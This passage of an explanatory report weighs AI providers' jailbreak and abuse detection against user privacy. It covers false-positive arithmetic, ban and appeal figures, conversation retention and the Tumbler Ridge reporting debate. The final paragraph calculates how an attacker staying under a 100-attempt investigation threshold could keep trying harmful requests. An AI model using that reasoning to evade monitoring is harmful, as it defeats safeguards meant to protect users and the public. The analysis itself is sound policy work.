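Even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose a million people retry a refused request and 1,000 of them are attackers. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and 9,990 honest people. Human reviewers can correct many of those mistakes, but they would have to read the conversations of all 10,890 people.

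Anthropic's published figures give a rough idea of how often people contest its decisions. The recent ones come from its *System Trust and Reporting*, and the older from an earlier report.

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4% | 11% |

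The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of the 2026 total, but most banned users never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably far lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The bans also cover violations such as using Claude from an unsupported country, so these figures don't measure how often Anthropic mistakes honest users for jailbreakers.

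OpenAI and Google let users appeal, but an appeal can't always restore access. For example, after blocking a person's safety identifier in a developer's app, OpenAI can't currently unblock it. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Including figures on appeals against violence-related suspensions would help show how much OpenAI's new policy harms honest users.

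Cross-chat monitoring affects people who never break a rule, because a company can't look for patterns without keeping or analysing ordinary conversations. Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Anthropic logs each access. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

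Safety summaries keep much less text, but a mistake in one can affect a user's later chats. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. OpenAI uses them only for serious safety concerns, so most ordinary conversations should be unaffected.

The Tumbler Ridge attack increased the pressure to monitor more and report sooner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police when the company first flagged the account, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) described further lawsuits in September. The law professor Michael Geist favoured a different response in his op-ed *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), which treated the case as a question of balancing safety against privacy.

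How long a company keeps records affects both sides of that balance. Suppose a service investigates any account that sends 100 versions of the same harmful request within its retention period. An attacker who stays just below the threshold could make about 1,200 attempts a year if the service keeps records for 30 days, and about 660 if it keeps them for 55. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once that year with the shorter period and 48% with the longer one. But with the longer period, the service would also hold nearly twice as many conversations at any time, almost all of them from people who had done nothing wrong.
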